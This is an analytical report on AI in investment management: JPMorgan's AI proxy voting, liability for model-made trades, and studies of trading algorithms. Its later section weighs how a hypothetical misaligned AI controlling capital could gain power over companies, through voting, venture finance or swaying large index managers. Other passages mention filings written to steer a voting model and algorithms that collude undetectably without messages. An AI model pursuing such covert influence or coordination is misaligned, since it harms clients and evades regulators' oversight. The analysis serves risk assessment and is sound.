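A better test would track JPMorgan's votes on items that come up every year, such as executive pay at the same companies, and compare them with the votes of similar managers. Outsiders can do this because US funds have to publish their votes. JPMorgan stopped using the advisers' recommendations before it replaced their research with its own, so the test could help separate the two effects. A change between 2024 and 2025 would point to the loss of the recommendations, and a further change in 2026 would point to the switch in research.

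### The executive order and the option not to vote

On 11 December 2025, less than a month before JPMorgan's memo, President Trump signed an executive order on proxy advisers. He accused them in the order of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" and told the SEC to consider making them register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. The law firm Foley Hoag's *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers* (2026) notes that the order also gave tasks to the Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department, and that a court ruling limits the SEC's power over the industry.

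The advisers had already become less supportive of the proposals that critics complained about. Both ISS and Glass Lewis recommended a smaller share of environmental proposals in 2025 than the year before, as The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* reported. Average support for those proposals fell from 21% to 15%.

The order also raised the question of whether managers who follow the same adviser count as a group. US law requires investors who act together and own more than 5% of a company between them to disclose it, which would be hard for managers who had never spoken to each other. *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*, an article by lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicts that the industry would challenge any rule treating such managers as a group. If regulators adopted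 one, managers who all followed one supplier's AI could face the same question.

By early August 2026 the Justice Department had withdrawn a 1987 letter saying it would not take antitrust action against ISS. The department cited "significant competition concerns", according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. In December the SEC published its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which confirms that a manager and client can agree that the manager won't vote, or will only abstain. The guidance encourages them to reconsider voting in passive strategies, which here include quantitative and systematic funds as well as index funds. A quant fund could therefore let a model choose its shares and not vote them.

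Managers can also use "mirror voting", splitting a fund's votes in the same proportions as everyone else's, or let the fund's investors choose how to vote (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). Abstaining and mirror voting both give more weight to investors who still vote independently. Index funds own about 19% of the US stock market. If they all abstained, an investor with 2% of a company's shares would cast about 2.5% of the votes. A manager that used AI to keep voting cheaply would gain influence without buying more shares.

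Vanguard, the index fund manager, has concentrated on letting investors choose how their funds vote. By the end of July 2026, 507,000 people with $151 billion in its funds had picked a voting policy from a menu, up from 82,000 people a year earlier. Their holdings are still less than 4% of the roughly $4 trillion that Vanguard (2026) says is eligible. Weighted by assets, 38% of the choices were for siding with the company's board, 28% for the funds' own policy and only 1% for mirror voting.

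A menu of voting policies can't capture the views of a saver who trusts the board on pay but not on pollution. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) discusses using AI to represent individual shareholders. An agent could ask this saver about her views and apply them to every ballot, which she would not have time to do herself. But it would have to interpret vague wishes, as Robinhood's agents do when a customer asks for a "moderately safe" portfolio, and she would be unlikely to check thousands of votes.

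### How to test a model on real ballots

A high rate of agreement between a model's votes and those of experienced people can be almost meaningless as a test of the model. JPMorgan voted with management on 89.5% of proposals in 2025, so a program that always voted with management would have matched the firm at that same rate. A model that also matched a third of the firm's votes against management, without wrongly opposing management on any other proposal, would agree with the firm 93% of the time and still miss about 7,000 of its 10,611 votes against management.

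So a useful test would focus on those objections and on contested votes. Even there, the people whose votes a model would copy don't always agree. JPMorgan lets each portfolio team vote its own clients' shares, and its teams split on 2,198 proposals in 2025. A model that gave every team the same recommendation might reduce the variety of opinion that the firm's rules allow.

The way a proposal is summarised may also affect how an AI model votes. In 2025 JPMorgan had to vote on a pay plan for Tesla's chief executive worth up to $1 trillion. One accurate summary is that he gets nothing unless Tesla meets ambitious targets. Another is that the first market-value target requires growth of only 7% a year, and that he would earn more than $15 billion for meeting it along with an operational target. JPMorgan's staff considered both points, met the company four times and voted in favour. A tester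 could give a model each summary separately, then both in either order, and see whether its vote changed. If it did, whoever wrote the summary would have more influence over the vote than the manager realised.

Companies write most of the documents that a voting AI reads, and they have a strong reason to tailor them to it. Start-ups already adjust their websites to suit venture firms' screening software. A listed company could go further, because JPMorgan publishes its voting guidelines. The company's lawyers could give a language model the guidelines and a draft of the pay section, ask how it would vote, and revise the draft until it answered yes, which they might manage without writing anything false.

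Hiding instructions to the AI in a filing would be riskier for the company, since filings are public and anyone could find the instructions later. Flattering but truthful text is harder to deal with. An asset manager could have the AI extract the figures before it reads the company's explanation, and compare the wording with last year's. The manager could also test the AI on pairs of filings that describe the same pay plan, one in plain language and one in persuasive language.

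At this scale, even a small error rate could affect many votes. JPMorgan voted on about ten items per meeting, so 3,000 US meetings would mean roughly 30,000 items. If the AI's summary were seriously misleading on 1% of them, JPMorgan would cast about 300 votes based on bad information. Most of those votes would be on routine items that pass anyway, so the mistakes would be less harmful but also less likely to be noticed.

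### Two advisers or a few models?

Some lawyers see JPMorgan's move as a sign that the advisers are losing influence. Winston Taylor's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* describes a two-firm consensus that is breaking up, and Foley Hoag expects votes to become more varied. Cost is the best argument for this view. Few managers can afford 31 specialists, but Daly imagined an AI agent that could read hundreds of ballots and recommend votes based on a manager's own values, "pretty much, for free". He added that people would need to train such agents and review their work.

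Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, argues instead that JPMorgan may be making itself a new gatekeeper. He overstates the firm's reliance on AI by claiming that it uses nothing else. JPMorgan also votes only on behalf of its own clients, whereas an ISS recommendation can move the votes of many managers at once, so replacing an adviser for its own use gives the bank less power over companies than the adviser had.

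That would change if many managers built their tools on the same model. Suppose 20 managers each hold 2% of a company's votes, and each manager's AI has a 10% chance of misreading a pay plan. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more managers get it wrong is about one in 140,000. If all 20 use the same model in the same way, there is a 10% chance that they all get it wrong, which would affect 40% of the votes. The average number of mistakes is two in both cases, but mistakes are more likely to change the result when the managers share a model.

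Managers can use the same model and still vote differently, because each can give it a different policy. For example, two managers who disagree about whether a chief executive should also chair the board will get different recommendations. Shared models are more dangerous when they get facts wrong, since a policy doesn't help if the AI has misread the document. They are also dangerous for managers who write no policy and just ask the AI how to vote, which would be the cheapest option and much like accepting an adviser's default.

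In-house AI also makes errors harder for companies to correct. A company that finds a mistake in an adviser's report can publish a rebuttal before the meeting, and every client of the adviser can read it. If a manager's private AI makes the same mistake, the company may see only that it lost the votes. SEC chairman Paul Atkins urged managers in December to rely less on any single source of voting advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). A manager that replaces two advisers with one model relies on a single source unless its staff regularly read the filings themselves and sometimes vote against the AI's recommendation.

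## Who answers for an AI's investment decision

A manager that relies on an AI to recommend votes or buy shares remains legally responsible for both. Nobody can sue software or collect damages from it, so the duties fall on the firm that uses it. A client who has lost money can therefore identify the responsible firm fairly easily, but will find it much harder to prove that the firm did anything wrong.

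### The duties when a model chooses

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes an adviser a fiduciary, with duties of care and loyalty. According to the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), the duty of care requires an adviser to understand the client's objectives and reasonably believe that its advice serves them. The adviser must also investigate an investment well enough not to rely on materially wrong or incomplete information, and keep monitoring for as long as the relationship requires. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to remove any conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The Schwab settlement was about such a conflict.

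Suppose a retired client asks for low risk, and a model puts 30% of her savings into a fund that doubles the market's daily moves. The SEC warns that such funds need daily monitoring and may be wrong for ordinary savers who have no short-term trading goal. Even though nobody at the firm picked the fund, the adviser has breached its duty of care if it had no good reason to think the model would choose investments that fit her objectives.

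Private-sector pension plans in the US also come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which requires the people in charge to act with the care, skill, prudence and diligence of a prudent person who knows the field. Courts mainly look at how those people made a decision rather than how the investment turned out. Trustees who carefully appoint a qualified investment manager are generally not liable for its individual trades, though they must monitor the manager. ERISA requires that manager to be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurer, so trustees can't appoint an AI model in that role.

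Under MiFID II, an EU law, a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must check that its choices suit the client's knowledge, finances, objectives and tolerance for risk. ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) applies this requirement to AI in services for retail clients. It makes a firm's management body responsible for decisions "irrespective of whether those decisions are taken by people or AI-based tools". ESMA also expects firms to control employees who use ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge.

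### What reasonable care requires

None of these duties requires a person to review every trade. In Law360's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026), the lawyer Theodore Edwards writes that US advisers should be able to explain in plain English what a model does and why it suits the task. Before using it to invest, they may need to back-test it, compare it with alternatives and try it in extreme conditions. Afterwards they should investigate odd results, retire a model that stops working and identify any clients it has harmed. Edwards considers human oversight appropriate where AI creates meaningful risk, for example in unusual messages to clients.

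A firm can meet this standard without being able to explain individual purchases. The firm might know what data its neural network uses, what the network forecasts and when it has failed, but not why the network bought shares in a particular company on a particular day.

Edwards also thinks a standard notice that a firm "may use AI" is unlikely to be enough where AI plays a material role. ESMA gives a similar list but stresses records, including records of the data and algorithms a firm used and every later change to them.

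Under one section of the Advisers Act, the SEC can penalise negligence without proving that anyone meant to deceive. In its order against Two Sigma, for instance, the SEC penalised the firm for leaving its model parameters open to tampering, without having to explain individual trades. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints* adds that firms using other companies' models should consider checking those companies' controls.

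Clients have a weaker remedy under the Advisers Act. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Transamerica v. Lewis* that they can sue under the Act to cancel the advisory contract and recover what they paid under it, but not for damages. To recover investment losses, they have to rely on the contract, state law or another statute such as ERISA.

### One loss and four possible defendants

A hypothetical adviser licenses a model from a developer and feeds it company accounts from a data supplier. The supplier records one company's $400 million debt as $40 million. The model buys $5 million of the company's shares for a fund, and the shares become worthless when the company collapses.

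| Defendant | What the client must generally prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | It broke the contract or failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | It may have tested the model properly and had no reason to doubt the figure |
| Model developer | It owed a duty to a client it had never dealt with, and built the model carelessly | The adviser decided how to use the model |
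| Data supplier | It owed the client a duty and was careless with the figure | Courts are reluctant to make a careless firm pay for a stranger's purely financial loss |
| Fund directors | They failed to oversee the adviser | Courts rarely punish an honest, informed decision that turns out badly |

The adviser is the obvious one to sue because it dealt with the client. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) notes that customers could hold a manager accountable even for a system it bought from someone else. The manager could then try to recover the money from the supplier, if their contract allows it. A claim over a fund's losses often belongs to the fund rather than to each investor, so an investor may have to persuade the fund to sue, or get a court's permission to sue on its behalf.

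If the firm has kept the model and its data, an expert can test whether the wrong figure caused the purchase by correcting the figure and running the model again. This test doesn't require anyone to explain the purchase. For the three-stock fund's program, one rerun would be enough.

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it buys the shares in 70 of 100 runs with the wrong figure and in 40 of 100 with the right one. If the error never stopped the model from buying, correcting it would have prevented 30 of the 70 purchases, or 43%. Civil courts usually ask whether the error more likely than not caused the loss, so the client could narrowly lose. If the model bought in only 30 runs with the right figure, correcting the error would have prevented 57% of the purchases, and she could win. Nobody can run this test if the developer has withdrawn that version of the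 model.

When nobody can explain a trade, fault is harder to prove than causation. A client can ask a human manager why he trusted a debt figure, and his answer may reveal that he ignored a warning. If an opaque model made the trade, the client has to show that the firm chose, tested or supervised the model badly, and the firm holds most of the evidence.

A firm might also argue that it isn't liable because the AI's independent decision broke the link between the firm's conduct and the loss. Simmons & Simmons doubt that this would persuade a court in the short term. The argument would also sit awkwardly with the firm's own marketing if it had promoted the AI's independence as a selling point.

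### Tyndaris v VWM

In 2017 Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, hired the investment manager Tyndaris because he wanted a fund that traded without human intervention. Tyndaris's system, K1, came from the Austrian company 42.cx and analysed news and social media to predict US share prices. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) reports that Li let K1 manage $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was his own and the rest borrowed.

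On 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures. Prices fell after bad inflation figures and triggered a stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses. The position was down only about 1.4%, but that came to $20.5 million, or 8% of Li's own money. The index recovered within hours.

Tyndaris sued Li's company, VWM, for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses. Li said he had understood that K1 would use deep learning to set the stop-loss each day. Raffaele Costa, who had sold him the system, said he had told Li that people would set it. The founder of 42.cx said that K1 was designed only to produce signals about market sentiment, and that Tyndaris decided what to do with them. If so, the software predicted the market wrongly that morning, but people chose the stop-loss rule that locked in the loss from a temporary fall.

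VWM's main argument was misrepresentation, which avoids much of the problem of opacity. A court can compare what a salesman promised with what the system did, without knowing why K1 expected the market to rise. English law also helps clients who prove that a false statement led them to sign, because the other side then generally has to show that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

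The trial was due in 2020, but the case appears to have settled, and no published judgment decides who was responsible. The English courts therefore still haven't ruled on how a prudent manager should use such a system or how much human intervention is appropriate, both questions the parties had raised. NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?* raises a third question, whether a rich and sophisticated investor should have borne the loss himself.

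### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal did rule, but on a contract between traders rather than a manager's duty to a client. In April 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the market-making orders on its platform. This left few orders on the platform. Its software then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

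That price, 10 bitcoin for one ether, was about 250 times the market rate and came from a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. A court can set a contract aside if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, but here two programs had made the deal without any person knowing about it. The majority decided that the programmer's knowledge counts, from the time he writes the program until it makes the contract. They asked whether he knew that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

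B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, did not set the price expecting other traders to accept it by mistake. He added it partly to keep his program running when other orders were scarce, and partly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine broke its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, disagreed. The morning after the trades, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so he knew at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance thought a court should be able to cancel trades that both sides recognise as a fundamental mistake as soon as they see them, if nobody has yet relied on them. His approach would be much easier to apply to a learned model, because it doesn't require a programmer who foresaw the trade.

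The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. A neural network with fixed parameters can also give the same output for the same input, but no programmer chose its responses. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

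Suppose a trading model learns by itself that trading at absurd prices is profitable whenever an exchange malfunctions. Its programmer didn't intend this, so the victims might have no remedy under the majority's test. But the court also considers what the person running a program learns later, so a firm that noticed the pattern and let the model continue could lose. The firm couldn't safely avoid looking either, because the court treats deliberate blindness as knowledge.

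### Lying about AI

Regulators find it easier to punish firms that exaggerate their use of AI, because they can compare the advertising with what the firm does. In March 2024 two US advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges over such claims. In a criminal case, a self-styled hedge fund chief pleaded guilty to deceiving investors with claims that AI ran his high-frequency trading. His criminal restitution would also satisfy his $4.1 million settlement with the SEC (Ruscoe, 2025, *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal*).

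These cases protect savers only when a firm lies about its use of AI. They would not protect the clients of a firm that used a poor model exactly as advertised and warned them about the risks.

### What regulators have changed

In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter duty of loyalty for firms that use AI and similar tools to deal with investors. Stinson's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers* explains that firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise the conflicts of interest involved. If an adviser's app learns to encourage trading that is profitable for the firm, the existing duty allows the adviser to disclose the conflict and ask for consent. The proposal would have required the adviser to stop the app from putting the firm's interests first.

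The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) notice says that any future rule would need a new proposal. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025), the SEC also dropped a plan to regulate how advisers outsource work. That plan could have covered some suppliers of models and data.

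Since then the SEC has relied on inspections and discussion. Goodwin's *2026 SEC Exam Priorities for Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) lists AI among the agency's examination priorities for the year to September 2026. Proskauer reports that the SEC's Brian Daly has asked whether an AI agent might have to register, and who is liable when its output is wrong. In February 2026 Daly acknowledged that such questions remain open but argued that collaboration and guidance can resolve them (Orrick, 2026).

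In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what the regulator expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, barely covers portfolio management. It places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. A model that helps decide whether to lend someone €5,000 can therefore face stricter rules on testing and human oversight than one that invests €500,000 of their savings. ESMA found no apparent high-risk uses in its survey of securities firms, although 76% of firms said the Act affected them strongly or moderately. ESMA also published a briefing for supervisors on algorithmic trading in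 February 2026.

### Real duties or paperwork?

ESMA concluded in March 2026 that existing financial rules "seem fit for purpose", with extra detail where necessary. Past enforcement supports this view, as the SEC dealt with AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Schwab without any special law on AI. Clients also generally can't recover losses from a human manager who researched a share carefully and was wrong, so it would be odd to demand more of a careful firm that used a model.

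Wolk (2026) points out in *How To Reconcile AI Opacity And Advisers' Fiduciary Duties* that adviser standards were written when human judgement drove every recommendation. Once a model makes the choice, a firm can meet much of its duty with a test report, a monitoring schedule and a signature. FINQ's ETFs already come close to this, because their named managers don't choose the shares.

The SEC's successes also provide only limited reassurance, because in all three cases people had hidden or ignored something they knew about. If AXA Rosenberg had tested its code sensibly, still missed the error, and disclosed it as soon as it was found, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, but the clients could have lost nearly as much.

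So the law can usually hold a firm to honesty and a careful process, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has thought about a particular investment. The duty of loyalty is even harder to apply to a model, because it concerns the adviser's conflicts of interest. If a model favoured certain companies for reasons unrelated to the firm's profits, the adviser might have no conflict to disclose, and clients who still earned ordinary returns would have no loss to claim. The adviser might have breached its duty of care by failing to notice, but probably only a regulator would have a reason to pursue the breach.

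## Whether control of capital would give a misaligned AI power over firms

A model that secretly favoured certain companies would gain power over them only if its choices changed what those companies do. It could try to influence them by trading their shares, voting those shares, or supplying new money with conditions. Almost any AI-run fund can trade, but trading is by far the weakest of the three methods.

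### Refusing to own a company

A fund that sells its Ford shares takes no money from Ford, but the sale can still affect the company indirectly. The new owner may vote differently, although an investor who sells in protest usually passes the votes to someone who cares less about the issue. The sale may also lower the share price, which raises Ford's cost of capital (the return investors require for funding it), so fewer new factories look worth building.

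Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated the effect on the cost of capital when socially conscious investors refuse to hold companies they consider harmful. A simplified version of their formula is:

extra cost of capital ≈ MRP × *V* × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over cash. *V* is the targeted companies' share of the stock market, and γ is the share of investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse to hold these companies. ρ is the correlation between the targeted companies' returns and those of the other companies. If ρ is close to 1, the two groups are near-substitutes, and other investors will buy the unwanted shares at a tiny discount.

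In slides from 2023, Berk and van Binsbergen set the premium at 6%, *V* at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93. The table varies γ and keeps their other figures. The last column gives the extra annual return investors would require on $10 billion of a targeted company's capital.

| Share of wealth that refuses | Extra cost of capital | On $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006% | 0.000014 points | $1,400 |
| 2% | 0.004 points | $0.4 million |
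| 33% | 0.11 points | $11 million |
| 50% | 0.22 points | $22 million |
| 80% | 0.88 points | $88 million |

The first row roughly matches the share of the market that Bridgewater's $4.5 billion AI fund would hold if it owned only US shares. The $1,400 is too small for a finance director to notice. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that the refusing investors would have to make up over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

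Shunning a single company hardly raises its cost of capital. The full formula also multiplies by the square of the targeted shares' volatility relative to the market's. Suppose a company makes up 1% of the market, has twice the market's volatility and has a correlation of 0.5 with the other shares. If investors with 2% of all wealth refuse to own it, its cost of capital rises by 0.06 × 0.01 × 0.0204 × 0.75 × 4, or about 0.004 percentage points, much the same as before.

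The theory fits what happened when companies joined an index of socially responsible US shares. Their prices rose by only about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. But the formula assumes that other investors can buy freely, so a small company whose shares rarely trade could suffer more, particularly if it had to sell new shares at the time.

### Voting instead of selling

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them in a model where companies can pay to stop polluting. Suppose a company can prevent $3 million of harm to others at a cost of $1 million. A shareholder who owns 0.001% of the company would lose $10. If she values other people's welfare at one ten-thousandth of her own, the net benefit of $2 million is worth $200 to her, so she votes to stop the pollution. If most shareholders care at least this much, the company stops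 polluting.

Selling shares in polluting companies achieves less than voting, because investors who don't care about pollution partly offset the sales by buying more as the price falls. If 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies clean up. But when most investors are purely selfish, selling achieves more than voting, because votes then achieve nothing and selling has at least some effect.

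A misaligned AI would usually be in that second position. Hardly any other shareholder would share its goal, so it would lose the votes and could influence the firm only weakly, by selling its shares. To win a vote, it would have to propose something that other investors wanted for their own reasons.

In the model, a small shareholder votes for a costly measure because she bears almost none of the cost, while a founder with a large stake resists it. An AI voting its clients' shares would bear none of the cost, so the loss wouldn't restrain it either, and nothing ensures that the measures it votes for would benefit anyone else.

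### How Engine No. 1 won with 0.02%

In May 2021, Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that had announced its existence six months earlier, won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board over management's opposition. It held 0.02% of the shares, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). Despite the fund's win, the vote counts suggest that a small stake would not be enough for an AI to take over a giant company's strategy.

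BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street controlled about 21% of Exxon's shares. Because only 72% of the shares were voted, their stake came to nearly 30% of the votes cast (Van Wert, 2021, *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil*). Each backed at least two of Engine No. 1's candidates.

| Engine No. 1's candidate | Votes | Large index managers in favour | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | 1,511 million | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street | Yes |
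| Gregory Goff | 1,426 million | BlackRock, Vanguard | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | 1,218 million | BlackRock, State Street | Yes |
| Anders Runevad | 295 million | None | No |

Karsner finished about 73 million votes ahead of management's best-placed losing candidate. Engine No. 1's own shares supplied fewer than a million votes. BlackRock had 6.6% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*, or very roughly 280 million votes, so Karsner would have lost without BlackRock's support. Three large public pension funds supported Runevad as well, but he lost by a wide margin.

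Engine No. 1 also had a good case. Exxon's market value had halved in a decade while its net debt rose from $8 billion to $63 billion. Charlie Penner, who led the campaign, held more than a hundred meetings with institutional shareholders and argued mainly that the board had managed the company badly. An AI could prepare a hundred tailored pitches in an afternoon, but its power would then come from persuasion, which would require very little capital.

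Influencing the large holders' votes would give a misaligned AI much more power over firms. A model that advised all three index managers could have great influence without owning any shares, as a proxy adviser can when many funds follow its recommendations. JPMorgan's Proxy IQ advises only one manager, which holds shares worth less than 2% of the US market.

Bridgewater's AI fund holds almost no votes in companies, because it is a macro fund that trades futures and currencies. If it buys $100 million of S&P 500 futures, it gains or loses as if it owned shares in all 500 companies, but it can't vote at any of their shareholder meetings.

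### New money comes with conditions

An investor who gives money directly to a company can ask for something in return. These hypothetical deals show how much more influence the same sum can buy:

| Use of $10 million | What the investor gets |
|---|---|
| Shares in a listed company worth $250 billion | 0.004% of the votes |
| A stake in a start-up worth $50 million after the investment | 20% of the company, typically with a board seat and some vetoes |
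| A buyout of a $20 million company, with the other half borrowed | All the votes, and so the power to replace the directors |
| A loan to a company earning $4 million a year | Interest, plus legally binding conditions |

A venture investor can often veto a sale of the company, an issue of new shares or large new debts. The investor may also provide its money in stages, so a founder who ignores its wishes risks running out of money before the next payment. A buyout investor can dismiss the management, so it doesn't need vetoes.

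Lenders write their conditions into covenants. The loan in the table might require the company to keep its debt below three times its yearly earnings. The debt starts at 2.5 times earnings, but if earnings fall to $3 million it becomes 3.3 times, and the lender can demand early repayment. The lender will often agree to wait if the company sells a division or cancels a project. A lender therefore has little say in a company's decisions unless the company is struggling, when it has a great deal.

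Berk and van Binsbergen also expect direct finance to have much more impact than selling shares, if the investor funds projects nobody else would. Refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because another investor will step in. If a factory costs $10 million to build and will be worth only $8 million to its owners, ordinary investors won't fund it. An AI that wanted the factory built could fund it with its clients' money, at a loss to them of $2 million.

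Venture capital gives an investor the most influence over companies per dollar, but people still negotiate the terms and sit on the boards. Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, allows only humans to be directors. A misaligned AI would need a partner at the venture firm to argue for its deals and then act on its advice for years. Screening software can reject start-ups by itself, but that gives it no influence over how the others are run.

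### Trading algorithms that learned to collude

Models can also harm a market without any hidden plan. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two trading algorithms have access to an asset's true value. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total orders, so the algorithms' trades reveal some of their information.

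Suppose the market expects an asset to be worth $100, but the algorithms know it is worth $112. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1. Ignoring the random traders, the possible results are:

| | Units each buys | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | $108 | $16 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3 | $106 | $18 |
| One buys 4, the other holds back at 3 | 4 and 3 | $107 | $20 and $15 |

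Both traders do better if both hold back, but each could gain by buying more while the other holds back. Human traders would normally need an agreement to keep holding back. The algorithms had none and could not communicate. Each used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a score for every possible trade in every situation, usually picks the trade with the highest score, and occasionally tries one at random.

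The algorithms learned to hold back anyway. In a market with few random trades, their profits were about three quarters of the way from competitive levels to those of a perfect cartel, and about 10% higher than if they had competed. When the price moved further than it should have if both were holding back, both punished this by trading aggressively for about two rounds, then held back again. Dou and colleagues confirmed this by adding unexpected orders of various sizes. The algorithms ignored the smallest and reacted to the larger ones.

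When there are many random trades, an algorithm can't tell from the price what the other algorithm did, so punishment can't work. The algorithms still held back, because of a flaw in how they learn. If a large purchase loses money through bad luck, the algorithm lowers its score for that choice and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low. But if the purchase makes money through good luck, the algorithm repeats it and soon corrects the score. This bias is strongest for large trades because they are riskier. Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity".

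Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it can't happen without agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, and it matters legally because courts in antitrust cases mostly look for communication or shared intent. But whatever the algorithms' behavior is called, other traders lose money and prices reflect less of the algorithms' information.

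The simulations don't show that algorithms collude in real markets. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, the main tests used only two of them, and collusion weakened as more joined. Even if real funds colluded this way, they would profit at other traders' expense rather than gain control of companies. The result is more relevant to detection, because two copies of a misaligned model could coordinate without exchanging a message that an investigator might find.

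### Do language models trade alike?

Language models may be less likely than people to copy one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a classic test of herding first run on finance professionals. Each trader had some private information and could see what others had done. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their own information to follow the crowd in up to 9% of decisions, and the professionals did so in about 20%.

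Models that never copy each other can still make the same trade if they reason similarly. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to a gap between price and value, and compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining trades tended to be. Coming from the same company had no clear effect. Seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported statistics imply.

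Ross and colleagues then ran simulated markets. When the models had accurate information, their similarity helped, and prices stayed closer to the true value as models replaced random traders. In another version, every model saw eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing errors then grew with the models' share of trading, reaching five to seven times the baseline when models did all the trading.

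That test was harsh, because the comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, every trader saw the same comments, and the market contained no sceptical humans. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, are less capable than today's best. If similarity does rise with capability, newer models would be more alike, but they might also be better at recognising bad commentary.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* covers two systems. In the older one, 3,505 accounts, all using the same Qwen model, traded cryptocurrency with their owners' money in February and March 2026. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Over three weeks, the average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47%. But the agents had only 12 tokens to choose from, and there was no comparison group of human traders choosing from the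 same tokens.

The cause may also have been the software around the model rather than the model. In the newer system, each agent saw a list that included the day's three biggest gainers. Agents chose the third-biggest gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. Whoever decides how many gainers the list shows can therefore influence where money goes without changing the model or owning any of the assets.

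Evidence from other laboratory markets is mixed on how varied the models' behaviour is. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models mostly kept prices near the true value and ended with more similar portfolio values than people did. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested a wide range of models and found that they behaved very differently from one another. So it matters a good deal whether funds use several models or one.

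### One model behind many funds

Mixing models reduces the errors they share, but only up to a point. Let σ² be the variance of one model's trades after removing its response to mispricing, and ρ the average correlation between models. The variance of the average of *N* models is then:

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

As funds add models, the variance falls towards a floor that more models can't lower. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of about 0.021 for a single model and a floor of about 0.010. Ten models would bring the variance down to about 0.011, and another ninety would barely reduce it further. If a hundred funds all used the same model in the same way, the variance would stay near 0.021.

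*The Self Driving Portfolio* warns that agents sharing one language model can turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet", and recommends using several models. This is sensible, but Ross and colleagues' results suggest that using models from different companies may help less than a fund would hope. Ordinary optimisers whose calculations don't involve a language model should add more variety.

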